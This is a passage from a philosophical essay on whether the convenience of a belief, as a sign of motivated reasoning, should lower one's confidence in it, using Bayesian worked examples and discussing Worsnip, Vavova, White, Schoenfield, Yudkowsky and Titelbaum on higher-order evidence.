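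The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment also gave written reasons. These discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and other legal and policy considerations. They did not mention the defendant's characteristics, which had a large effect, so a reader could not have detected that effect from the written reasons alone.

Suppose a skilled judge can write a respectable opinion 95% of the time when her reading is the better one, and 80% of the time when it is the worse one. A respectable opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, in favor of her reading, which is very weak evidence even though the opinion may contain no mistake a critic could point to. It is stronger evidence when the judge is less skilled or the law is clearer, because a bad reading is then harder to defend.

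Having to write out their reasons constrains judges to some extent. They sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a decision, couldn't, and changed their vote. Kunda found the same limit on motivated reasoning generally. So Wasserstrom's defense rules out the crudest abuses. It helps Amy less, because Worsnip stipulates that she always has sophisticated arguments, so she presumably managed to justify all nine of her convenient opinions in writing.

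The defense also concerns a slightly different question from the one about her beliefs, because a ruling can be lawful, properly reasoned and binding even if the judge is too confident that it is correct. Courts have to decide the cases they take, and recusal rules require a judge to step aside if she owns shares in a company in the case, but not because she has political convictions. Amy therefore can't suspend judgment on the bench as Connor could at home. If she thinks it 60% likely that a statute originally meant what she would like it to mean, she can rule on that basis, but she shouldn't write that its meaning is plain.

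## From probable bias to lower confidence

Connor, Bernie and Amy all have some reason to suspect that they are biased, though Bernie's may be very slight. This bears on what they should think about tax, trade and the law only if two more of Worsnip's steps are sound. The first is that evidence of motivated reasoning is evidence that a belief is irrational. The second is that evidence that a belief is irrational is a reason to hold it less confidently.

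### Whether a motivated belief is irrational

Motivated reasoning typically distorts how much weight people give to their evidence. Suppose Connor is undecided about income tax and reads two equally strong arguments, one against it and one in its favor. Each should shift his odds by a factor of 4, in opposite directions, so he should end up undecided. But he lets the unwelcome argument in its favor shift his odds by a factor of only 2, and he finishes with odds of 2 to 1 against income tax, or a credence of 67%. He has considered both arguments and committed no obvious fallacy, yet he is more confident than his evidence allows. This is the kind of irrationality that the argument from bias to lower confidence requires.

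Worsnip admits that other cases are less clear. A wish might affect only which evidence a person collects. If Connor read a dozen libertarians and no egalitarians but weighed what he read fairly, his belief would fit the evidence he had. The philosopher Thomas Kelly sees no epistemic irrationality in this, because he thinks choosing what evidence to gather is a practical matter. Other philosophers, including Worsnip, think we can criticize such choices on epistemic grounds too.

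Bernhard Salow argued in 2018 that people can't knowingly rig their evidence in favor of what they want to believe, because knowing about the rigging keeps the evidence from supporting the belief. Suppose Connor tells an assistant to send him only studies that make income tax look bad. If such studies would exist whether or not the tax was bad, he would receive one either way. Receiving one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives him no evidence about whether the tax is bad.

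Kelly and Salow could both be right about Connor, at different times. Before he notices that he has read selectively, his evidence may support his belief. Once the belief's convenience makes him suspect that he has, the dozen books become weaker evidence than they seemed. He should then be less sure of his view, even if he held it rationally before, so in his case the argument could work without the claim that he was irrational.

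Cases where bias affects only how someone gathers evidence may also be rarer than they look. A student's wish to do well may keep her from thinking of her bad grades, but she still knows about them. If everything she knows counts as her evidence, she has misjudged what that evidence supports.

The other difficult case involves luck. Connor's wish makes him find the arguments against income tax convincing and the arguments for it weak, and the arguments against it happen to be much stronger. Philosophers distinguish between having good evidence for a belief and holding the belief because of that evidence. A juror who has heard conclusive proof of guilt, but votes to convict because he dislikes the defendant's face, has the evidence without basing his belief on it. As Worsnip points out, Connor does seem to base his belief on the good arguments, and his wish only explains why he finds them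 good. Anyone who calls him irrational has to show that the arguments are not the real basis of his belief, or else revise the usual account of basing a belief on evidence.

Worsnip leaves these cases unsettled, but replies that the person involved can't tell them apart from ordinary ones, because biased weighing, biased gathering and lucky bias all feel like following the arguments. If Connor learns that motivated reasoning probably produced his belief, he can't assume it was a harmless kind, so he has at least some evidence that he was irrational.

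How much evidence he has depends on how common the harmless kinds of motivated reasoning are. Suppose that 60% of motivated beliefs are poorly supported, compared with 20% of other beliefs. If the chance that Connor reasoned from a wish rises from 40% to 55%, as in the billionaires example, the chance that his belief is poorly supported rises from 36% to 42%. The increase is small, but the step requires only "some evidence". The step would fail if convenience were mostly a sign of the harmless kinds, and nobody has given a reason to think it is.

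### What bias adds to disagreement

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains his belief and is his reason for it. A wish or an upbringing can explain a belief without being a reason for it, and White asks why learning about such a cause should worry anyone.

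He suspects that the real worry is usually disagreement. Connor knows that plenty of intelligent people think income tax is just, and perhaps that should trouble him whether or not he is rich. As Worsnip replied, a match between opinions and interests suggests bias on both sides, whereas scattered disagreement shows at most that one side has reasoned badly. (It doesn't show even that if the same evidence can make more than one opinion rational.)

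Suppose Connor and an opponent are each right 90% of the time on questions like this, and both answers were equally likely at the outset. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong and nothing indicates which, so Connor's credence should be 50%. If opposing interests have made both of them less reliable to the same degree, it should still be 50%. White is right about this case, because the disagreement alone already brings Connor's credence to 50%, and the bias gives him no reason to lower it further.

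Suppose that only Connor has a stake, and that it has reduced his reliability to 70%, while his opponent's is 90%. The chance that he is right and his opponent wrong is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. The chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. Connor's credence should therefore be 0.07 ÷ 0.34, or about 21%. When one side is more likely to be biased, that side has much more reason to doubt its belief than disagreement alone would give it.

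Bias can also matter when nobody disagrees. Vavova points out that if a dictator had brainwashed people, the absence of dissenters would be no comfort. White had considered a version of G. A. Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, although any it admitted would reject the distinction that Cohen accepted at Oxford. White agrees that Cohen should still worry, but thinks he would be worrying about disagreement with these merely possible students. Vavova objects that for any belief, some possible person would reject it, so possible disagreement can't be what makes Cohen's case special. She thinks disagreement and irrelevant influences are both evidence of error, but often of different errors. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably made a slip, whereas an influence such as indoctrination suggests a systematic mistake.

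White also doubts that anyone has explained how graduate students would come to share their professors' opinions for bad reasons. He thinks it unrealistic to suppose that they are bullied or treat their teachers as gurus. Worsnip replies that a student need only want to fit in and not seem obtuse. That gives the student a reason to want the local view to be right, and motivated reasoning can then lead the student to believe it.

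### Harmless causes and a coin in the head

Many irrelevant influences are obviously harmless. White would not believe that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His studies have no bearing on when Hume was born, yet nobody thinks he should be less sure of the date because of them. So we need to know why Connor's wealth matters when White's studies don't.

Worsnip answers that White's education is no sign that he formed his belief irrationally. If anything, people who have studied philosophy are more likely to be right about Hume's dates. Convenience matters because it is evidence that a belief came from a process that often goes wrong, so pointing out a belief's cause is never enough to cast doubt on it. Someone who tells Jennifer that she only believes something because of her upbringing needs a reason to think that upbringings like hers worsen people's judgment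 on that subject.

White does accept that you should lose confidence in a moral belief if you learned that a coin tossed inside your head had settled whether you believed a certain act was wrong. He thinks this is because you can't really have been reasoning about morality at all. If that is the explanation, the comparison gives Connor no reason for doubt, since he has reasoned about tax at length.

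Worsnip changes the example so that the coin sets off a process of reasoning. If it lands heads, you go through the best available reasoning that the act is wrong, and if it lands tails, the best reasoning that it is permissible. Either way, you end up with a belief and a set of arguments you find convincing. Learning about the coin seems just as disturbing as before, so the presence of reasoning alone can't protect a belief. Worsnip thinks motivated reasoning is very similar, with a wish in place of the coin.

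The coin is an imperfect comparison because it determines the conclusion whatever the evidence is, whereas people generally give up a conclusion they want if they can't make a decent case for it. A wish is therefore much less worrying than the coin when the question has a clear answer. But a clever person can find respectable arguments both for and against the claim that taxation is just, so a wish could determine their conclusion almost as the coin does.

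### How far confidence should fall

We can estimate the size of the reduction by treating Connor's judgment like a medical test. To work out how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill, we need to know how common the illness is and how often the test is right. For Connor, let *a* be his credence, before he weighs the arguments, that income taxes should be lower. Let *r* be his reliability, the chance that his judgment is right whichever answer is correct.

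There are two ways he could come to judge that taxes should be lower. The claim could be true and his judgment right, which has a probability of *a* × *r*. Or it could be false and his judgment wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*). By Bayes' rule, his credence after making the judgment should be

*a·r* / (*a·r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*))

If *a* is 0.5, the result is simply *r*. An unbiased Connor who was right 90% of the time could be 90% confident.

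In the earlier example, a billionaire who wants lower taxes has a 0.55 chance of being biased. Suppose that a biased billionaire's opinion is no better than a coin toss, because he would have reached it whether or not it was true. Connor's reliability is then a mixture of the two possibilities:

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.68

His credence should fall from 0.9 to about 0.68. He can still think that taxes should probably be lower, but at odds of about 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

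Convenience explains only part of this drop. Bias affected 40% of the billionaires in the example, so Connor's reliability would have been 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74, even if his opinion had been no sign of bias. The drop from 0.9 to 0.74 is due to how common bias is among people like him, and the further drop to 0.68 is due to his opinion being convenient for him. A billionaire who wants higher taxes has only a 12% chance of being biased and can be about 85% confident.

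A person who had always allowed for possible bias therefore has less to change. In *A Bayesian analysis of debunking arguments in ethics*, the philosopher Shang Long Yeo makes a related point about arguments that moral beliefs have dubious origins. He thinks such arguments affect only people who had given their moral intuitions a weight as evidence within a certain range, and that they can show that people should lower their confidence by some amount, but not that they should lower it below some threshold. Worsnip suspects that people may sometimes keep a belief even when they have strong evidence that it is irrational.

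Whether Connor can keep his belief depends a lot on where he started:

| Credence before weighing the arguments | Credence if his judgment is right 90% of the time | Credence if it is right 68% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The claim that taxes should be lower is ordinary, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting credence. The claim that all income tax is theft is much bolder, and someone who had not yet heard the arguments might give it 0.2 or less. Connor relied on his own judgment to make this bolder claim seem likely, so with that judgment in doubt, he should think the claim is probably false. But its convenience is not evidence against it, so as long as his judgment is better than chance, his credence should not fall below its starting point.

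The other figures are uncertain too. Treating a biased opinion as a coin toss is harsh if people need some supporting evidence to believe what they want to believe. If biased billionaires are still right 70% of the time, Connor's credence should be about 0.79. If only a tenth of billionaires are biased, the probability that he is biased is 17%, and his credence should fall only from 0.9 to 0.83. Amy's ten rulings could raise the probability that she is biased to 82%, which would leave her about 57% confident in each of the readings that suit her.

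The 90% accuracy assumed for an unbiased judgment is probably too high. If people with no stake in income tax were right about it 90% of the time, nine out of ten of them would agree. (The example assumed that an unbiased billionaire was equally likely to hold either opinion only because we didn't know which opinion was right.) If disinterested people are divided on the question, their judgment can't be nearly that reliable. If it is right 60% of the time, Connor should never have been more than 60% confident, and a 55% chance of bias reduces this to about 55%. On very controversial questions, the difficulty of the subject should lower his confidence more than the discovery of bias does.

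Philosophers disagree about whether this model is compatible with standard theories of perfectly rational credence. It also requires Connor to set aside his own assessment of the arguments when he chooses *a* and *r*, and people who accept that convenience matters disagree about this requirement.

### Independent reasons for doubt

Vavova uses an example to defend setting one's own assessment aside. In an experiment, you watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convinces you that they do. Then the experimenters write to say that the videos shown to half the participants contained hidden cues, which led those participants to find the data compelling whatever its merits. The experimenters won't say which half you were in.

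It would be absurd to reply that the data really were compelling, so you must have been in the unprimed half, because that reply relies on the judgment in question. The experimenter can dismiss the possibility that she was primed because she has no evidence that it happened, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that it happened to you. If unprimed readers are right 90% of the time and primed ones half the time, your credence should be 0.7 by the instrument formula. Connor, with his 55% chance of bias, is in a slightly worse position.

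Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. The reason must not depend on the belief or on the arguments for it. So Connor can't cite the strength of his case against income tax as evidence that his wealth hasn't affected him. He can cite facts about other rich people, or about when he formed his opinion.

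She doesn't give a rule for how much to revise. The amount depends on how strong the evidence of an influence is and how badly the influence distorts judgment, which correspond to the 0.55 and the coin toss in Connor's calculation. A person could have a very strong reason to become slightly less confident, or a weak reason to become much less confident. Some evidence of error doesn't show which way to revise, because it doesn't show the direction of the distortion. Connor knows that money would have pushed him toward thinking that taxes should be lower, so he should move the other way.

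Vavova also describes a version of the case in which Cohen need not worry. In it, students tend to adopt the opinions of charismatic teachers, and Harvard's leading philosopher was charismatic while Oxford's was dull. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that Harvard's students were led astray, without assuming that his own opinion was right. Connor would be in a similar position if he had good evidence that the billionaires he knows want admiration much more than money, and that they get it by favoring higher taxes. Their wishes would then bias them toward the opposite opinion from his.

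She rejects a stricter principle that people must lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Someone deceived by a perfect illusion could never find such a reason, because the illusion would extend to anything he might use as a check. Her own principle requires people to lose confidence only when they have actual evidence of error. The general possibility of bias is therefore not enough to make Connor doubt his belief, but the evidence on how wealth affects opinions matters.

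### When the evidence allows more than one answer

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that many people need not worry about what caused their beliefs. She defends permissivism, the view that people can sometimes respond to the same evidence in more than one rational way. For example, paleontologists who know the same facts disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to call most of them irrational. On her version, they disagree because they have different epistemic standards, or ways of weighing evidence, and more than one set of standards is reasonable.

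She then asks what is worrying about an irrelevant influence. Suppose a student solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip a reason-distorting drug into her coffee. She should be less sure of her answer. One explanation is that there is a significant chance she reasoned irrationally, and another is that there is a significant chance her answer is false. Both fit this case, but they give different results for someone who grew up in a religious community, believes in God, and learns that she would have become an atheist on the same evidence if she had grown up elsewhere.

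Schoenfield assumes that theism and atheism are both rational responses to this person's evidence, and that either upbringing would have given her reasonable standards. She would then have ended up with a rational belief either way, so learning about her upbringing gives her no reason to think her belief is irrational. But if she sets aside her religious reasoning, she has to admit that her belief could easily be false.

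Schoenfield thinks this second worry would rule out too many beliefs. She imagines a perfectly rational man alone in a cave who weighs the arguments about God, with no drug or community to influence him. He knows beforehand that belief and disbelief would both be rational, so he has no reason to expect that the one he arrives at will be true. If that were enough to make him give it up, nobody could rationally hold a belief on a question that permits two answers, and permissivism would be false. She concludes that an influence should significantly reduce confidence if it probably made the belief irrational, but not if it merely selected one rational belief over another.

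This conflicts with the instrument formula, because *r* measures how often a judgment is true, not how often it is rational. If the evidence about God permits both answers, rational people's judgments will be right only about half the time, and under the formula even the man in the cave should return to the confidence he started with. Someone who accepts Schoenfield's argument and thinks the justice of taxation is a question of this kind should not use the formula for it.

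Vavova points out that even if several sets of standards are reasonable, bias or wishful thinking can make people violate their own. Connor may be doing this if he demands much more from an argument for taxation than from one against it. The convenience of his belief is evidence that he is violating his standards, so, on Schoenfield's view, it is a reason for him to be less confident.

Schoenfield herself makes this exception for Cohen. He went to Oxford as an adult, so the opinion he acquired there may clash with standards he already had. A religious belief acquired in childhood is less likely to clash, because the rest of the person's outlook developed around it. By the same reasoning, Connor should worry more if he turned against income tax after he became rich than if he learned to oppose it as a child.

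That seems too lenient if his wealthy parents taught him standards that suited them. His interest in low taxes would have shaped all his later reasoning about the subject, but he could keep his full confidence as long as the standards were reasonable. Schoenfield admits a seeming tension here. A permissivist would refuse a pill that replaced her standards with different reasonable ones, because she thinks her own are more likely to lead her to the truth. Yet if she learned that she had taken such a pill long ago, she would have no reason to doubt the beliefs it gave her. Schoenfield answers that people properly judge the pill by the standards they have at the time. This is unlikely to reassure anyone who was disturbed by Worsnip's coin, which also leads to well-argued beliefs on either side.

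### Changing one's mind or checking again

Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures give a different account in a 2015 paper on how irrelevant influences bias belief. According to Worsnip, they think that such a discovery undercuts a justification, as the red light shining on the wall does. But they hold that it undercuts only the way the person holds the belief, not the support that the evidence gives it. On this account, learning that a desire influenced Connor would leave the case against income tax as strong as it was. Connor would no longer be justified in relying on that case, but a schoolteacher who found the same arguments convincing would be as justified as before.

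This explains why the belief's convenience for Connor is a problem for him and not for everybody. But it leaves him in the odd position of having evidence that would support a credence he can't justifiably hold. Worsnip thinks the two philosophers conceded too much. In his view, evidence about a person's own bias can change what their total evidence supports, in which case Connor and the schoolteacher no longer have the same evidence.

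One could also treat a mild sign of bias mainly as a reason to investigate. On this proposal, strong evidence that a wish produced a belief requires the holder to revise it. Weaker evidence gives some reason to doubt the belief, but not enough to require a change of mind. It also gives the holder a reason to find out more about the wish's influence, or to look for new evidence that doesn't depend on that influence. Bernie might read the economists he had dismissed, or ask someone with no ties to the unions to summarize them. He would deserve credit for doing this, but it wouldn't be irrational not to if he had no time or had lost interest in the subject.

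The proposal is attractive if people either believe something or don't, since a small chance of bias is no reason to abandon a belief. It is harder to defend if confidence comes in degrees, because weak evidence can then justify a small change. A 17% chance of bias lowered Connor's confidence from 0.9 to 0.83, which is still a reduction, even if he might ignore it for most purposes. The advice to check a belief also makes sense only if discovering that it is convenient is some evidence that it is wrong. If Connor should remain exactly 90% confident after learning that his belief suits him, he has no more reason to check it than any other belief he holds with the same confidence.

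## The objection that only the arguments count

Connor could accept all these estimates and still refuse to change his mind about tax. He could say that his money may explain why the case against income tax appeals to him, but only arguments about property, consent and government can show whether the tax is theft. Vavova finds it tempting to think that people should base their beliefs on evidence and arguments, not on where they were born or what school they attended. Anti-Significance applies this thought to convenient beliefs, and on that view Connor's wealth is irrelevant.

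### The genetic fallacy

Logic teachers warn students against the genetic fallacy (judging a claim by its origin) and ad hominem arguments (attacking the person instead of the argument). For the term "genetic fallacy", Worsnip cites a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Someone who brings up Connor's billions seems to make both mistakes.

It would indeed be a fallacy to say that Connor is a billionaire and therefore income tax is just, because what billionaires want has no effect on what is just.

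But Significance requires only a weaker conclusion, that the belief is less well supported than Connor thought. Imagine a woman who reads ten past three on a station clock, then learns that the clock stopped last week. She should not conclude that it isn't ten past three, but she should be less sure that it is, because the clock was her only reason for thinking so. If her phone also shows ten past three, learning about the clock should hardly change her confidence.

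Connor can object that he is not in her position, because he opposes income tax on the basis of arguments, not because a certain billionaire opposes it. Anyone can read those arguments, and they haven't changed.

### When an argument makes motives irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) makes a similar point in terms of probability. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener sensibly trusts the geologist more. Then both present full, equally good technical cases with accurate references. If the listener can follow the technicalities, the geologist is now at most slightly more credible. People still want to hear the arguments after learning who made a claim, but once they fully know the arguments, the speaker's identity tells them little more.

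Statisticians call this screening off. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should think there is a 90% chance, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Applied to Connor, the idea is that his motives add nothing once we know his argument:

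P(claim | argument, motive) = P(claim | argument)

The objection is right when the reader can check the argument completely. If a man has bet $1,000 that 91 is not a prime number, and he points out that 7 × 13 = 91, the bet gives no reason to doubt him.

Connor can't check his case against income tax in this way. He knows only how good the arguments seem to him, and his wishes may have affected that. Suppose half the arguments he reads for lower taxes are sound. An unbiased reader accepts 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones, so an argument that she accepts has a 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 82%, chance of being sound. A reader who wants lower taxes accepts 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the flawed ones, so an argument that he accepts has only a 0.95 ÷ 1.65, or 58%, chance of being sound, though he may feel just as convinced as she does by the same argument.

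Another example in Yudkowsky's post fits Connor better than the sprinkler does. When someone rolls two dice, the result of the first gives us no information about the second. But if we know that they add up to 7, and then learn that the first shows 6, we can infer that the second shows 1. Similarly, an argument's quality and Connor's wishes both affect how convincing he finds it. Once he knows that he is convinced, discovering that he strongly wished to be convinced gives him a reason to think that the argument's quality contributed less. So Connor's wealth is relevant under the same theory of probability that makes the bet about 91 irrelevant.

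Motives also matter when someone has selected the arguments, as with the assistant who sent Connor only studies that made income tax look bad. Partial selection weakens the evidence without making it worthless. Suppose there are twelve studies of a tax cut, each with a 70% chance of a favorable result if the cut helps the economy and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A librarian picks three at random, and all are favorable. Their combined likelihood ratio is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7, so a reader who began 50% confident that the cut helps should now be about 93% confident.

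Now suppose a lobbyist for the cut read all twelve and chose three favorable ones. He could do this whenever at least three were favorable, which is almost certain if the cut helps and about 75% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so the reader should be about 57% confident that the cut helps. The reader has the same three studies in each case, and all of them may be sound.

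A reader can solve this problem by finding the other nine studies. It is harder to solve when the selection happens in Connor's own memory, as Kunda describes, because he is then both selecting the evidence and judging it.

Yudkowsky accepts that an argument's source always matters somewhat in practice, because good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence and it can take decades of experience to judge whether a step in an argument is strong. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the post that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Screening off is a good defense for a mathematician whose theorem wins her a prize, but Connor has to weigh one moral principle against another, and he can't show anyone a calculation that settles how much each should count.

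### Reading the arguments again

If the problem is that Connor may have misjudged his arguments, he could judge them again. White thinks that discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief should only lead people to reassess their arguments, not directly lower their confidence. If the arguments still look good, they can stay as confident as they were.

Worsnip replies that the same bias can affect the reassessment. An accountant who added up a column while tired can add it up again once rested, but Connor will still want lower taxes when reassessing the arguments.

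The biased reader may learn little from a second reading. If his two readings were independent, an argument he accepted twice would have a 65% chance of being sound, up from 58% after one reading. But if the same wish makes him miss the same flaws each time, the chance stays at 58%. If he wrongly assumes that he is unbiased, he will think the second reading raised the chance from 82% to 95%. Following White's advice could leave him further from the right answer than not rereading at all.

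Rereading is more useful when the result goes against Connor's wishes. If we again treat the two readings as independent, an argument that he accepted the first time and rejected the second has only an 18% chance of being sound. So he has good reason to reread his arguments and take any flaw he finds seriously, but much less reason to feel reassured when he doesn't find one.

### Facts about tax and facts about Connor

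Another defense of Anti-Significance begins with evidentialism, the view that people should believe whatever their total evidence supports. The size of Connor's fortune isn't evidence about whether taxing income is just, so it seems unable to change what his evidence supports. If so, an evidentialist should tell him to ignore it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurized plane. She correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which impairs people's reasoning while they feel clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude are right only half the time. It would be reckless for her to stay as confident as she was, but the oxygen in her blood has nothing to do with how much fuel she has. If her gauge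 readings guaranteed that she had enough before she looked at the altimeter, they still guarantee it afterward.

Many philosophers reject the obvious answer that hypoxia undercuts Aisha's evidence in the way a red light undercuts the evidence that a wall is red. Someone who learns about the light can still think that looking red is usually a good sign of being red, and that they were right to rely on it before they knew. But Aisha has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion.

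David Christensen accepts that higher-order evidence is unusual in this way and concludes that it requires people to bracket some of their other evidence, setting it aside even though they still have it. Bracketing stops Aisha from citing her calculation as proof that she is thinking clearly, the kind of circular reply that Vavova ruled out in her example of the videos. But it also means that Aisha no longer believes what her total evidence supports, so anyone who accepts bracketing has to give up evidentialism or restrict it.

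Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan argue that there are reasons to suspend judgment that aren't evidence about the question. If so, Aisha could have a good reason to suspend judgment even though her evidence favors one answer. Eyal Tal, in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, objects that suspending judgment is an attitude like belief and disbelief, and is rational only if the evidence is balanced in the right way, so we can't simply default to it when we are unsure what our evidence supports. Lord and Sylvan's proposal also fits Aisha better than it fits someone with a mild sign of bias. A billionaire whose credence should fall from 0.9 to 0.83 needs a reason to be slightly less confident, not a reason to suspend judgment.

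A third proposal keeps evidentialism but says that Aisha has less evidence than she seems to. According to Justin (2024), in *Higher-Order Evidence in Science*, Javier González de Prado thinks that people possess a fact as evidence only if they are in a position to use it competently. A pilot with signs of hypoxia is not in that position, so she doesn't have the gauge readings as evidence about her fuel. But Aisha was in fact thinking clearly, and it is hard to see why she should lose her evidence merely because she had grounds for worry.

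Worsnip thinks philosophers gave up on ordinary undercutting too quickly. He thinks it can work once we recognize that evidential support is holistic, meaning that how strongly one piece of evidence supports a claim depends on everything else the person knows. He has put off a full defense of this. If it failed, he would rather give up evidentialism than say that convenience doesn't matter.

Undercutting looks more promising in Connor's case than in Aisha's. Nothing she learns can make a valid deduction invalid, but Connor's arguments don't guarantee their conclusion. They depend partly on how much weight a principle about property should have against one about fairness, and his main guide to that is how strongly each principle strikes him. That is good evidence only if his sense of such things is reliable, just as a thermometer's reading is good evidence only if the thermometer works. His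 wealth is a reason to doubt that his sense is reliable on this subject.

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo points out another difference between hypoxia and the red light. The light casts doubt on the belief that the wall is red but not on the belief that it isn't, whereas hypoxia would cast doubt on whatever Aisha had concluded. Convenience works more like the light, since an interest in low taxes casts doubt mainly on the answer that supports low taxes.

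Justin argues that scientists would be irrational to do much of what they do if Anti-Significance, the view that higher-order evidence has no bearing on first-order beliefs, were true. A systematic review may grade the existing studies of a drug's side effect as very poor without adding any data. A significance test shows how often chance alone would produce a result like the one observed. Justin thinks that in both cases scientists rightly become less confident because of evidence about their evidence. A defender of Anti-Significance has a decent answer, though Justin rejects it. The defender can reply that both procedures help to show how strongly the data supported the conclusion in the first place, and that neither gives information about the scientist's state of mind.

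Medical trials provide a closer parallel. Reviewers trust a trial's results less when the doctors who judge whether patients have improved know who received the drug and hope that it works. They do so even if they haven't identified any patient whose progress a doctor misjudged. The doctors' hopes affect how much we can learn about the drug from their reports, though those hopes are not facts about the drug.

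### Mistakes about rationality

The most ambitious defense of Anti-Significance comes from the debate about disagreement. In 2005 Thomas Kelly defended the right-reasons view. Suppose two equally capable people assess the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. On this view, the one who assessed it correctly should stay as confident as she was, because the evidence supports her conclusion as well as it did before she learned of the disagreement. Applied to convenience instead of disagreement, the view amounts to Anti-Significance.

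In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Michael Titelbaum (2015) derives this view from a principle that most philosophers accept. He calls it the Akratic Principle, after *akrasia*, the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. According to this principle, nobody can rationally hold a belief while believing it is irrational for them to hold it. Someone who thought "income tax is theft, but it is irrational for me to think so" would violate it.

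Suppose Connor's situation requires him to believe that income tax is theft, but misleading evidence of bias also makes it rational for him to think that this belief is irrational. Then some fully rational combination of beliefs must include the thought that his belief about income tax is irrational. If the combination leaves out the belief that income tax is theft, it isn't fully rational, because his situation requires that belief. If it includes the belief, it violates the Akratic Principle. Either way there is a contradiction, so no such situation can exist. Titelbaum concludes that no evidence can make it rational to think that a required belief is forbidden. He extends this to the Fixed Point Thesis, that any mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality.

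Titelbaum has a second argument for people who suspect a trick. If rationality required us to believe whatever an authority told us, and an authority told us it was irrational to believe authorities, we would have to believe this, and we would then hold a belief that we considered irrational. The rule must therefore have an exception. Titelbaum argues that exceptions for a few awkward cases are not enough, because several rules can combine to cause the same problem. He thinks the exceptions have to cover every false claim about what rationality requires.

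Titelbaum's view has results that are hard to accept. If a trusted professor accidentally writes a false rule of logic on the board and a student believes it, Titelbaum has to say that the student's beliefs are rationally flawed, though he is assessing the beliefs and not blaming the student. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), a paper against the Fixed Point Thesis, starts from the platitude that a belief can be rational and still mistaken, whatever it is about.

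In another of Titelbaum's examples, Greg correctly works out the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a thousand expert mathematicians tell him he has got it wrong. Titelbaum admits that it feels preposterous for Greg to have to stand by his answer, but thinks the Akratic Principle is more fundamental than this feeling. Kelly himself has used examples with such crowds of experts to argue against the right-reasons view, and since 2010 he has defended a less extreme one.

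How could Greg know that he is the one who got it right? Titelbaum answers that his view is only about what people should do *if* they assessed the evidence correctly, and isn't meant to help them find out whether they did. He adds that if Greg could find the answer before he met the mathematicians, he still can, because he can go through the sum again.

This answer is much weaker for Connor. Titelbaum leaves open whether rationality requires only those conclusions that are sufficiently obvious or accessible to the person. If it does, Connor's arguments may not require any particular belief about tax, since able people have long studied the question without agreeing. In that case the Fixed Point Thesis would not protect his opinion. If rationality also requires conclusions that nobody can reliably identify, Connor may be required to oppose income tax, but he has no good way to find that out.

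Titelbaum's argument also concerns belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment, whereas Significance only requires a drop in confidence. He allows that the mathematicians' testimony might weaken Greg's justification, so long as it never makes Greg's total evidence support the opposite conclusion. So a person could accept the Fixed Point Thesis and still think that Connor's confidence should drop from 0.9 to 0.83.

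Some defenders of Anti-Significance, known as level-splitters, reject the Akratic Principle instead. They think Connor should judge tax by his arguments and judge his own reasoning by the evidence of bias. If the arguments are in fact strong, he should be confident that income tax is theft and may also think that this belief is probably irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a strange consequence, which Sophie Horowitz pointed out in 2014. If Aisha may keep her conclusion about the fuel while suspecting that hypoxia produced it, she may do the same on every later flight. Each time, she can count her conclusion that there was enough fuel as correct, because she believes there was enough. She could build up a record of apparent successes and conclude that hypoxia never affects her. Connor could likewise check his opinions about tax against what he believes is the truth, and conclude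 that his wealth has never misled him.

### Misleading or superfluous

Tal avoids this result by dismissing the evidence of bias altogether. If Connor's belief is rational, any sign that it is irrational is misleading. If it is irrational, his original evidence already requires him to change it, so the sign is superfluous. Connor can know that the convenience of his belief is either misleading or superfluous, though he doesn't know which. Tal concludes that rationality requires him to ignore that convenience.

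He compares this with a traveler who is morally obliged to reach Rome. She has directions that she knows are accurate and can easily follow. Someone offers her a second set, which will either get her to Rome faster or send her somewhere else at random. She clearly should refuse it. For Tal, Connor's original evidence is like the accurate directions, because it is a perfect guide to what Connor should believe.

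Tal recognizes that the traveler can follow her directions easily, whereas we often can't tell what our evidence supports. In a closer comparison, her accurate directions would be in a language she reads badly, the second set would be a simple map that was usually right, and she would be foolish to refuse the map.

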